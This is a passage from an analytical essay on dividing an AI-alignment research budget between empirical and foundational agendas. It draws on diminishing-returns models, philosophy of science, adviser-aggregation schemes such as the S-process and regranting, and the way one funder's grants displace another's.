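If a funder has 70% credence in the empirical agenda, that agenda's share rises from $58 million to the full budget as c goes from 20 to 200. Raising the credence from 60% to 80% with c fixed at 50 moves less money. The speed of diminishing returns therefore matters at least as much as the credences, although the camps argue almost entirely about which of them is right. When returns diminish slowly, small changes of opinion also have large effects on the split. With c = 200, the whole budget moves from one agenda to the other as credence in the empirical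 agenda falls from 62% to 38%.

The two agendas can have different values of c. If foundational theory needed twice as much money as experiments to make the same progress (c = 100 for theory and 50 for experiments), its share would fall from $29 million to $15 million.

An adviser's estimates may imply a value of c without the adviser noticing. The adviser in the earlier example expected the next $10 million to add 0.7 points in the empirical agenda and 0.6 in the foundational one. Raising the empirical agenda's chance of success from 20% to 21% removes only one-eightieth of its remaining chance of failure. If each further $10 million removed the same fraction, the tenth would still add 0.63 points, more than the first $10 million would add in the foundational agenda. This adviser should therefore want the empirical agenda to get all the money, even though the two original estimates are close.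 The funder should ask each adviser about the last $10 million of a large grant as well as the first.

The rule is simpler if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of an agenda's money does the same amount of good. The funder then maximises 0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(100 − x). The marginal values, 0.7/x and 0.3/(100 − x), are equal at x = 70, so each agenda's share of the budget equals the funder's credence in it. This holds for a budget of any size.

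Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why a research field might have logarithmic returns. Suppose the field contains many separate problems, their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Solving all the problems at one level of difficulty would then cost about ten times as much as at the level below, for the same benefit. A companion essay, *Part 4* (2015), cites supporting data on drug approvals and historical research progress. But Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the start or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Alignment research is young, and its foundational researchers hope for such a discovery. The logarithmic curve also makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so a funder who followed it would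 never drop an agenda.

Matching shares to credences is still a reasonable default for a funder who can't estimate c. In the example, a 70/30 split is less than three percentage points worse than the best split, whatever the value of c.

According to *Resource Allocation across Fields* (Ottaviani, 2019), some of the largest public funders instead divide money among fields in proportion to the applications each receives. If 160 empirical and 40 foundational researchers each asked for the same amount, the empirical agenda would get 80% of the budget and the foundational agenda 20%, whatever the funder believed about either. Ottaviani also shows that more accurate evaluation in a field reduces applications there, so fields whose proposals are hard to judge can get more money under this rule. The rule lets a funder avoid taking sides, but the number of applicants is poor evidence of what an extra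 dollar would achieve.

### Dividing scientists between methods

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem for dividing researchers instead of money. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build models of it. They all agree that the X-ray method is more promising, so each rationally chooses it, and the community never finds the structure because only the models would have worked. Someone directing all the chemists would have assigned a few to the less promising method.

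Kitcher derives the best division of N scientists between two methods as n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where n is the number using the better method, p₁ and p₂ are each method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly those chances rise as scientists are added. With N = 100, k = 1/c and chances of 0.7 and 0.3, this is the funder's formula. By Kitcher's condition for dividing the scientists at all, the funder should split the budget only if c is below about 118.

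He then asks whether ambitious scientists would divide themselves between the methods as a director would. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some scientists will switch to the less popular method because they would have fewer rivals for the prize. When each method's chance of success rises quickly as scientists join it, the first method's share of scientists settles at p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which gives a 70/30 split in the example. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gives a similar defense of rewarding only the first discoverer. He argues that this practice allocates resources efficiently when a second success brings society little extra benefit.

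Alignment research fits that last condition, but a funder shouldn't expect researchers' ambition to divide them well between the agendas. If each million dollars in the example stood for one prize-seeking researcher, 77 of the 100 would choose the empirical agenda at c = 20, when the best number is 58. At c = 50 all 100 would choose it, because even the first person to switch to the other agenda would have a slightly worse chance of the prize. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers have no test for one, so they are more likely to compete for publications, jobs and grants than for a prize for solving the problem.

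Other philosophers have questioned these models as a whole. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that the results change considerably if scientists don't know what everyone else is working on, or disagree about each method's chances of success, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Alignment researchers do disagree about those chances. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from repeating experiments, and that the argument for the reward assumes findings are reliable. These criticisms weaken the claim that scientists will divide themselves efficiently. They weaken the formula less, because a funder can set shares directly, though it still has to estimate the chances.

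### Agendas that need each other

Dung and Mai give reasons to doubt the example's assumption that only one agenda helps in any given world. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as AI systems colluding or capabilities jumping suddenly. Three techniques that developers can easily add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. These are rewarding answers that people prefer (the standard method), using AI judges, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

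Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Representation engineering finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then adjusts them. It is close to the funder's empirical agenda, whose probes use similar signals. Dung and Mai judge that debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering might miss one that learned to pretend early in training. Debate could fail if the debaters collude, but collusion does not affect representation engineering. Both could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

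These ratings are exploratory judgements. The favourable rating for debate also relies on proofs about idealised debaters, which real training may not produce. But the analysis supports funding both agendas, and suggests also funding tests of whether developers can combine them.

The best split is more even if success may require both agendas. Suppose the funder moves 30% of its credence to worlds where it does, and divides the rest 70/30 as before. With c = 50, the best split changes from 71/29 to 61/39. Even with c = 200, the foundational agenda gets $6 million instead of nothing. Worlds where either agenda would be enough, and where their failures are independent, don't affect the shares, because a dollar reduces the chance of joint failure by the same proportion whichever agenda it funds. "Defence in depth", the engineering practice of layering safeguards, is therefore a weaker argument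 for spreading research money than it first appears.

### Parallel paths and learning from trying

In the 1950s the US Air Force had to decide whether to develop one weapon design or several at once. The economist Richard Nelson studied the question at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. RAND's longer summary adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. The Air Force could then compare the prototypes and pay to fully develop only the best.

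The value of such learning depends on how reliable the early evidence is. Suppose the funder plans to spend $100 million in each of two years and returns diminish slowly, with c = 200 for the two years together. Without learning, its best chance of success is 44.4%, with nearly all the money going to the empirical agenda. Now suppose it spends $10 million on theory in the first year, and the work reveals for certain which camp is right. It can then put the whole second-year budget into the right agenda, which raises the chance of success to 55.6%. If the evidence points to the right camp only 80% of the time, the chance is 49.9%. If it does so only 60% of the time, the chance is 45.1%, barely higher than without learning.

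Early evidence about alignment is probably on the weaker side, because progress is hard to measure. But a trial would barely reduce the funder's chance of success. Even if the funder gave theory $10 million in both years and learned nothing, that chance would still be within 0.1 percentage points of 44.4%.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that more approaches are worth funding when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. If five independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. The funder's formula, by contrast, favours concentration when each dollar achieves little. The two differ because Scherer asks how many projects are worth funding, whereas the funder has a fixed budget and can give more to one agenda only by giving less to another. His result is therefore a better argument for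 raising the total budget than for dividing it more evenly.

Researchers who learn from each other may also abandon a good idea too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choosing between methods whose success rates they didn't know. Each used the method that seemed better and updated on colleagues' results. When everyone saw every result, a few unlucky trials could turn the whole community against the better method, and nobody then collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Communities that shared less found the better method more often, but more slowly. Later work on the model called the ideal "transient diversity", in which scientists keep using both methods long enough to test them fairly but not indefinitely.

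Stomach ulcers are the standard historical example. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and researchers largely dropped the idea that an infection caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause and won a Nobel Prize. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) questions whether the 1954 study was the main reason researchers neglected the idea for so long, so the case may be a poor match for the simulation.

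*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) makes the more general criticism that restricting communication helps mainly when the methods are very hard to tell apart, and otherwise just slows everyone down. In one version of the simulation, the success rates were 50% and 49.9%. A funder doesn't need to restrict communication anyway, since it can protect a minority agenda by paying for it. But unlike ulcer research, alignment may not have time for a long fair trial if superintelligence is two or three years away, as Irving expects.

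### The case for concentrating

Most of the argument about concentrating research funding concerns individual researchers and groups. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on whether to give a few large grants or many small ones. Supporters of large grants argue that a group needs a critical mass of people and equipment, that secure money lets it take risks, and that the best scientists should get the most money. Opponents reply that large groups turn their leaders into managers, and that funding more people means running more experiments.

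The evidence mostly favours opponents of larger grants. Aagaard and colleagues found 19 studies that compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no benefit, worse results, or gains that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found that larger grants did better but did not check whether the gains tailed off. The size at which returns fell varied widely. At one American health institute, funding above about $300,000 brought only modest gains, while at another the returns on basic research diminished above roughly $4.5 million.

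Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, point out that large grants are better only if impact rises faster than funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, which studied successful researchers at a leading American institution, found that 10% more funding produced about 3% more papers, of slightly lower quality. If whole agendas responded to money at that rate, the funder's best split would be 78/22.

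These results apply only loosely to alignment funding. The studies count papers and citations, many of the studies concern biomedicine, and they compare people within fields rather than rival agendas. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is also far larger than the grants studied. The results do support dividing each agenda's money among several groups, which a funder can do whatever share the agenda gets.

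The formula already allows for a separate argument for concentration, which is that most agendas are weak and a funder who spreads its money will waste much of it on them. With c = 50, the foundational agenda gets nothing if the funder's credence in it is below 12%. The cut-off is 38% with c = 200 and under 1% with c = 20. Whether the funder drops an agenda therefore depends on what the money would achieve if spent on the alternative, as well as on the agenda's own prospects.

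Scarce talent can be a reason either to spread funding or to concentrate it. If an agenda has few capable researchers, extra money soon goes to weaker projects or higher salaries, so the funder should move on to another agenda sooner. But if both agendas need the same people, funding both may leave each understaffed. Funding can also bring in new people. For example, Coefficient Giving has paid for an institute to recruit leading mathematicians, who would probably not otherwise be working on probes. Scarce talent is therefore a reason to concentrate only when the agendas compete for the same people, which a funder can check by asking applicants what they would do without a grant.

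### Minimum viable size

Critical mass matters more for the choice between agendas. The formula assumes that the first dollar is the most productive, but an agenda may need a core team, computing power and a few years of secure salaries before it produces anything. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve, where progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. If each agenda can reach its full potential on less than $50 million, the funder should fully fund both. If each needs $100 million or more, the funder should give everything to the more promising one. Between those figures, dividing the money may still be best, even though neither agenda will reach its full potential.

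Suppose the foundational agenda has a fixed cost of $10 million a year, and c is 50 for both agendas once that cost is covered. The funder should raise its foundational grants from $29 million to $34 million, because the first $10 million only keeps the agenda running. With a fixed cost of $15 million, the best amount is $36 million, and the overall chance of success is 60.8%, barely above the 60.5% from funding the empirical agenda alone. Once the fixed cost passes about $16 million, the funder should give the foundational agenda nothing. A small grant is never the best choice here, because $15 million given to an agenda with a fixed cost of $15 million produces no progress.

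A promising agenda can also fail to attract researchers because it needs a minimum size to be productive. A single researcher who moves to an agenda below critical mass achieves little, so nobody wants to go first. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving their whole group at once. A funder can have the same effect with one large grant. But the threshold applies to an agenda's total funding, so even a small extra grant may be useful if other donors have already paid for a core team.

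### Spending now or later

The funder could also save part of its budget for later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research while its systems become more powerful than people. In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so gaining it earlier protects against more dangers. In the main scenario, moving extra computing power from customers to safety research, and using more of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

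Gan contrasts this with earlier economic models in which a society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer. But the case for early spending rests partly on an assumption that may not hold for grants. In Gan's model, the pace of safety learning depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, not the amount, so a given share produces as much knowledge early on as it does later, when it amounts to far more computing power. A funder's dollar may buy much more research next year, once AI systems can do more of the work.

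Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment research done a year from now will come too late to matter. Saving a dollar until then is worthwhile only if, when it isn't too late, the dollar would do at least 25% more good than it would now. Resolution's founders think AI could speed up theory by much more than that, which on its own would favour waiting. But people must choose the definitions, build the tools and train those who will judge the results before the better systems arrive. Saving everything for one large year would also bring diminishing returns, since good groups can hire only so fast.

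When to spend depends on the agenda. Tools fitted to today's models may soon be obsolete, so the funder loses less by delaying some empirical work until newer models are available. Foundational researchers need more lead time, but they may also gain the most from automation. The funder can therefore pay for a core team of theorists now and hold back money for computing power until the team shows that AI systems can produce theory worth checking.

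## Combining advisers who disagree

A funder who can't judge the dispute between the agendas will rely on advisers, who also disagree. The funder can average their estimates and act on the average, or give each adviser a delegated budget to allocate without the others' agreement. The same opinions can lead to quite different grants under the two rules.

### The same three opinions under both rules

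Suppose the funder asks three advisers how to divide $30 million of its $100 million among theory, interpretability and oversight. Theory is the funder's foundational agenda, and the other two are parts of its empirical agenda. Interpretability covers the probes for deception, and oversight here means training and testing existing models for honesty. Each adviser states, in points, the marginal value of $1 million in each area.

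| Adviser | Theory | Interpretability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 3.67 | 5.00 | 5.33 |

If returns are constant, a funder who acts on the average gives all $30 million to oversight, although only one adviser ranks it first. If each adviser instead controls $10 million, A gives it to theory, B to oversight and C to interpretability.

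The first result is worth 160 points by the advisers' average values, and the second, which comes from delegation, is worth 140. Delegation raises the total from 90 to 140 points by A's own values, but lowers it from 210 to 140 by B's and from 180 to 140 by C's.

The gap between the rules narrows when returns diminish. Suppose every marginal value falls linearly, reaching zero once an area has received $30 million. Averaging then gives about $13 million to oversight, $11.8 million to interpretability and $5.2 million to theory. Delegation still gives $10 million to each, because A would value the next million for theory at 6 points even after spending $10 million there.

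The funder may trust some advisers more than others. If returns are constant and B and C count equally, averaging gives theory nothing if A has less than 48% of the weight and the whole budget if A has more. With delegated budgets, theory gets A's share. A funder who gave A 30% of the weight, matching its trust in the foundational agenda, would let A spend $9 million.

### When averaging is the better rule

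In principle, a funder that only wants the best chance of success should average its advisers' estimates. If the advisers are honest, use the same scale and deserve equal trust, the average for each agenda is the expected value of the next dollar spent on it. The funder should then spend each dollar where that value is highest, as it did when it set the agendas' shares.

Averaging also cancels some random error. If three advisers judge independently and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average is typically wrong by about 6. When one adviser spends a delegated budget, no one else's judgment offsets his or her errors, and the adviser will tend to choose the projects he or she overrates most. Averaging therefore suits questions that all the advisers can judge from the same evidence, such as whether a team can run its experiments on the budget it proposes.

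The assumption of a common scale often fails. Wu and Dworkin (2023) point out in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* that review frameworks for science grants usually leave implicit what the grantmaker wants to maximise. A might have given theory a 9 because A thinks it is nine times as likely to succeed as B and C do, or only because A is an enthusiastic person. The funder reduces this problem by asking each adviser for the four estimates, since a 30% chance should mean the same thing whoever states it.

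Averaging also gives an uninformed score the same weight as an informed one. B may give theory a 1 because B studied the proofs and found a gap, or because B has never read any. Delegation relies on each adviser mainly in the area they think most promising, which is often the one they know best. It also lets an unusual project go ahead with one supporter, as a golden ticket does for a single proposal. But advisers may rate an area highly just because they work in it, and delegating the budget doesn't correct for that.

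### What exaggeration achieves

An adviser who knows the funder will average the scores has a reason to exaggerate their own. If A reports 15 for theory instead of 9, theory's average rises to 5.67 and it gets all $30 million. Under delegation, exaggerating achieves nothing, because A would spend the $10 million on theory anyway.

Giving every adviser the same number of points would not prevent this. In the example, each adviser already has 14, and A could put all 14 on theory. That would raise theory's average to 5.33 and cut the other two areas to 4.33, so theory would again get all the funding. B and C could respond by putting all their points on oversight. The scores would then reflect how well each adviser had guessed the others' tactics, and the funder would learn little about the agendas.

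Advisers can also game delegation. If B expects C to pay for a project they both like, B can spend the money elsewhere. Advisers may also overstate their expertise to get a bigger budget. Averaging is safer when the advisers have no stake in the result, which is true of few alignment researchers, or when the funder can later score their forecasts against events.

### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund built its method, the S-process, around delegation. The name is short for "simulation process", because the software lets participants simulate what would happen if the funder relied on different people. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps.

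1. Each recommender draws a marginal value curve for every application he or she evaluates. A simple curve needs only the value of the first dollar and the amount at which further money would do no good.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to defer to each one and how quickly that value falls as the recommender directs more money.
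4. The software assigns the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and from there to the application with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves.
5. The funder reviews the result, makes final adjustments and decides what to give.

The budgets are therefore unequal, and nobody fixes them in advance. Suppose the funder in the example values the first dollar directed by A at 6 and the first directed by B or C at 9, and each value falls linearly to zero at $30 million. A would direct $4.3 million and the others $12.9 million each. A could not get a larger budget by multiplying every score by ten, because the software uses A's curves only to rank A's own choices.

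In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws on his experience of four of the fund's rounds. He thinks people can still game the method somewhat, but that doing so would be obvious and so defeat the purpose. This protection depends on other participants recognising manipulation, so it would be weaker among strangers.

The fund also averages its recommenders' views by adding a simulated participant, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone's, weighted so that each person has equal influence. Real recommenders can then concentrate on projects they feel strongly about, while the simulated one supports projects that many of them like.

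In 2025, the fund recommended $1.61 million for MIRI, of which $1.56 million came from one group of three recommenders and nothing came from the synthetic recommender. For FAR.AI, $676,000 of $919,000 came from the synthetic recommender. These figures are only rough evidence of each recommender's preferences, because once one recommender has met an organisation's needs, the others have less reason to add money.

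The fund says its method generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about. Recommenders who object strongly can record their disagreement, as happened with two of the recommendations published in 2025. At least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but it remained on the list.

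### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its recommenders into a Main Track and two tracks themed around freedom and fairness. Before the round, the fund estimated that the Main Track would have by far the largest budget. Manifund reported results very different from those estimates.

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
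| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic mean | None | None | $10.40 million |
| Total | 12 | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

In 2026, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed about half the money, or around $10 million each, compared with just over $2 million for each person on the Main Track. The Freedom Track had also exceeded its estimate in 2025, when it recommended $13.99 million against the same estimate of $2–4 million. The estimates were not binding, and the funders could give more to a recommender whose choices they liked. In 2026 they gave more than twice the top estimate for the whole round.

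A track's name was also a poor indicator of where its money went. In 2025, applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.11 million from all the recommenders combined. An alignment funder that wants $10 million to go to theory should therefore restrict the delegated budget to theory.

The workload was also a problem. Mowshowitz and his colleagues had more than 200 applications even after a first filter, and the fund expected each person to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but still felt short of time. He particularly criticised having to return to every application several times, though his overall opinion of the process remained positive.

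Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the rounds, acknowledged in September that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. According to Manifund, he also said that the company had not facilitated some grants that evaluators had recommended. The company had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. It later said that it had been wrong to tell people that the panel could approve or veto grants.

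Confusion about vetoes is a serious problem when a funder delegates budgets. A recommender who expects a veto has a reason to choose safer projects, and the funder then loses much of what it hoped to gain by delegating. The funder can avoid this and still keep the final say if it announces in advance the grounds on which it will veto a grant. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew an already announced grant because of the recipient's public statements.

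### Lightcone Commons and regranting

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a version of the S-process adapted for many funders at once. Each funder lists the order in which it would like to spend its money, either directly on projects or through evaluators. When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would give it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest.

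Funders can see applications and nearly all evaluations before they commit any money. Habryka estimates that a funder who already has a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours, while one who has to learn which evaluators to trust would need about ten, and one who wants to choose projects directly about 50. The funder in the example could probably improve its grants with the least effort by spending those ten hours choosing advisers.

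Evaluators don't have to look at every application, which should relieve the pressure that Mowshowitz describes. But a proposal outside the evaluators' interests may then get no attention. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator would earn $200,000 on $10 million. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for telling funders what they want to hear. Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants, but it will take much longer to find out whether they were good.

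On the platform, no evaluator or funder can block another's grant. That protects unpopular research, but it makes harmful grants more likely, because one person's mistake is enough. Suppose a project would speed up AI capabilities, and each of fifteen evaluators has an independent 5% chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one wants to fund it is 54%. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". An alignment funder could let advisers block one another's grants because of possible harm, but not because they expect the research to fail.

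Manifund's regranting is the simplest form of delegation, since regrantors spend fixed budgets without curves or rounds. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million and averaging about $15,000. An adviser with $10 million would have to make about 650 grants of that size, and so would need either staff or much larger grants.

Regrantors often agree with one another or rely on the same people. Five gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligence. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 on his own to a new research group in Sydney, but wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion. If advisers share the same sources, the funder may get fewer independent opinions than the number of budgets it delegates.

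They also stray from their original plans. Marius Hobbhahn spent about half of his remaining money on Lightcone Infrastructure, though he had planned to support individuals who study scheming by AI systems. He may well have found a better use for the money. But the programme's largest recipients also include a feature film and a blogging fellowship, so a funder who can support only alignment research would need stricter terms.

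Some people in the field are already uneasy about how freely this money is given out. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, compares the present to 2022, when the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums to regrantors before the exchange collapsed. He asks which grants from that time were harmful, setting aside the fraud at FTX. Most of these programmes publish their grants, but few publish their results.

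### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving faced a broader version of this problem when it was called Open Philanthropy. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky described its policy of "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as relieving poverty, reducing the suffering of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. The organisation would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than putting all its money behind its best guess.

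Karnofsky argued partly from diminishing returns and partly from fairness. If the worldviews were people who didn't yet know which of them would control the money, they might agree to share it. There were also practical benefits, because staff who work in several fields learn about each and can expand any of them later.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one worldview. In the funder's example, the empirical agenda gets $20 million because it has two advisers. If the funder had asked B and C to share one budget, theory would have received $15 million instead of $10 million, even though nobody's opinion had changed. With equal budgets, a camp gets more money if it is counted as several camps. Weighting the budgets by credence helps, but the funder then has to estimate the credences, which is the judgement it hoped to avoid.

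Separate budgets can also leave out projects that everyone would accept as a compromise. Suppose a researcher proposes to test the assumptions of debate theory on human debaters. A values this project at 8 points per million, and B and C value it at 6. Each adviser has a favourite that scores higher, so nobody funds it. Yet if all three put their money into it, the total would rise from 140 points to 240 by A's values, and from 140 to 180 by B's and C's. Averaging the advisers' values would select this project, since its average of 6.67 is the highest.

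Discussion before the advisers spend their money can recover some of these gains. The S-process allows this discussion, and its synthetic recommender supports compromises even when no individual adviser would. A funder who delegates most of its money therefore has good reason to allocate part of it by the advisers' average. About a sixth of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round went this way.

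A more basic objection is that some of the funded views are wrong. If experiments on present models reveal nothing about superintelligence, money spent on them for that purpose is wasted, even if the budget was divided fairly.

### Parliaments and bargaining

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a more flexible way of acting under moral uncertainty, which is to imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Delegates can trade votes, so a minority can give way on questions it cares little about in return for support on those it cares about most. To stop a majority from winning every vote, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide each question, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

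Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a more mathematical version based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. A theory's gain from an option is how much better that option is, by the theory's own standards, than what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Their method selects the option that maximises the product of these gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory.

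The two agendas make a simple test. Suppose each cares only about its own share of the $100 million, and both would get nothing if they failed to agree. With x million dollars for the empirical agenda, the bargain maximises

x^0.7 × (100 − x)^0.3

The answer is x = 70. The funder with logarithmic returns got the same result, but here it follows from treating the agendas as negotiators, and it holds even if every dollar achieves as much as the one before.

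The difference can lower the overall chance of success. When returns diminish slowly, with c = 200, a funder who wants success does best by giving everything to the empirical agenda, for a 27.5% chance. If a negotiator for each agenda instead bargains over that agenda's own chance of success, the empirical agenda gets $68 million and the overall chance falls to 24.6%, because the other $32 million goes to the foundational agenda, where it does less good.

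The result of bargaining also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the majority would then take the whole budget, the minority has nothing to bargain with and gets nothing. Someone has to choose this fallback as well as the list of theories. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund*, a research group's post about a fund that offers such methods, had a related worry that the backgrounds of the fund's team could bias the process.

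One of the fund's methods is "lexicographic maximin", which picks the allocation that is best for the worst-served view, then for the next worst, and so on. With the three advisers, it gives each area $10 million, as equal delegated budgets do. But it protects the worst-served view no matter how implausible it is, unless the funder first decides which views deserve protection.

### Factual and moral disagreement

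These methods fit moral disagreement better than factual disagreement. Moral theories may have no common unit of value. For example, there is no agreed way to compare preventing a human death with sparing a thousand hens from cages, and no future experiment will settle the question. A weighted average of different theories' scores may therefore be meaningless. Bargaining avoids the comparison because each theory needs only its own scale.

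Advisers on alignment mostly disagree about facts. All three in the example want AI systems to be safe but differ about which research will help. The funder can therefore directly compare their estimates of each agenda's chance of success. Evidence can also change their minds, so it makes sense for them to explain their reasons to each other before settling on final figures. Diminishing returns, learning and the risk of exaggeration are still good reasons to spread the money or delegate it, but fairness to a theory is not a reason to fund it.

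Some disputes about alignment are partly moral. One adviser may care almost entirely about preventing human extinction, while another gives great weight to smaller disasters. They could agree on every probability and still recommend different grants. The funder should settle the moral questions itself, or give each set of values its own budget, before it combines the advisers' estimates. Otherwise an average will mix their forecasts with their values.

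The funder can average the advisers' probabilities to set each agenda's share of the funding, because every adviser can estimate, for example, whether findings on present models will carry over to later ones. It can then delegate the choice of projects within each agenda to specialists, because they know more about those projects than the other advisers do and an unusual idea may have only one supporter.

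Under the funder's earlier calculated split of $71 million for the empirical agenda and $29 million for the foundational one, A would control $10 million for theory, and B and C would each control $10 million for empirical work. The funder's staff would place the other $70 million, with $19 million going to theory and $51 million to experiments. If the funder later hired a fourth adviser who favoured interpretability, that adviser's budget would come out of the $51 million, and theory would still get $29 million.

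## Allowing for what other funders and applicants will do

An agenda's chance of success depends on all the money it receives, and other donors already support both experiments and theory. The plan to spend $71 million on experiments and $29 million on theory would be right if the funder were the only donor. Since it isn't, it should work out the best split of the whole field's money and use its own budget to get as close to that split as possible.

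Suppose other donors gave $60 million to the empirical agenda and $10 million to the foundational one. The field would have $170 million, and with c = 50 the best split would be about $106 million to $64 million. The funder should then give $46 million to the empirical agenda and $54 million to the foundational one, even though it still thinks the empirical agenda is more than twice as likely to be the one that helps. If the other donors gave the same amount to each agenda, the funder's own best split would remain 71/29. The rest of the example assumes that they do.

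### Displacement

Suppose a small funder gives an extra $5 million to the foundational agenda. The large funder notices that this agenda now has more than its best share and moves $2.5 million of its own money to the empirical agenda. The large funder now gives about $73.7 million to the empirical agenda and $26.3 million to the foundational one, so the $5 million gift has increased total funding for the foundational agenda by only $2.5 million. This effect, where one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same agenda, is called displacement.

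The large funder shifts half the gift's value from theory to experiments because, under the share formula, each extra dollar in the field should be split equally between the two agendas. With logarithmic returns the split should be 70/30, and theory would gain only $1.5 million. The small funder's gift adds to the field's money without changing how the field divides it. If the small funder had given its $5 million to experiments instead, the large funder would have shifted money to theory, and both agendas would have ended up with the same totals.

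That stops being true once the large funder has nothing left to withdraw. In the example, this happens when the small funder's gift to theory reaches about $58 million. If returns diminish so slowly (c = 200) that the large funder gives theory nothing anyway, it has nothing to withdraw even when the small funder gives its first dollar.

Displacement does no harm if the two funders agree, because the money goes where both want it. If the small funder has the opposite credences, with 70% on the foundational agenda, displacement reduces the good it expects from its $5 million by about 40%.

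### When other funders do not adjust

A large funder may not want to adjust to what others give. If it funds theory because it thinks every serious view deserves support, it will keep giving $29 million whatever others do. It may also have fixed programmes. Coefficient Giving organises most of its AI teams by theme, so a team that finds one group of theorists already funded may fund another group instead, which keeps the money in the same agenda.

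Funders also can't respond to grants they don't know about. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database omitted three large grants it had announced in 2026, including the one to Resolution. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The largest funders talk to each other privately, but a donor with $5 million may not hear what they plan. For these reasons, displacement within a single year is probably well below the 50% in the example.

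Sometimes one gift attracts another. According to Manifund, when Lightcone Commons launched, Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for its first round on condition that other funders also put in $10 million. If the large funder in the example matched the small funder's gift on top of its planned $29 million, theory would gain $10 million instead of $2.5 million. A matching offer has this effect only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere.

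A small funder should start by asking the large one what it would do if the small funder gave nothing. If the two agree about the agendas, the small funder can stop worrying about each agenda's share of the money and look for good projects that the large one has no time to examine. If they disagree, it should pay for work that the large funder has already decided not to fund, since the large funder has no money there to withdraw in response. It can also support organisations that want a second backer to depend less on the first.

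Another tactic is to wait until the large funder has set its budget for the year. But if each funder waits for the other to pay, a project they both like may get nothing. Lightcone Commons' rule for sharing costs removes most of the reason to wait.

### One dominant funder

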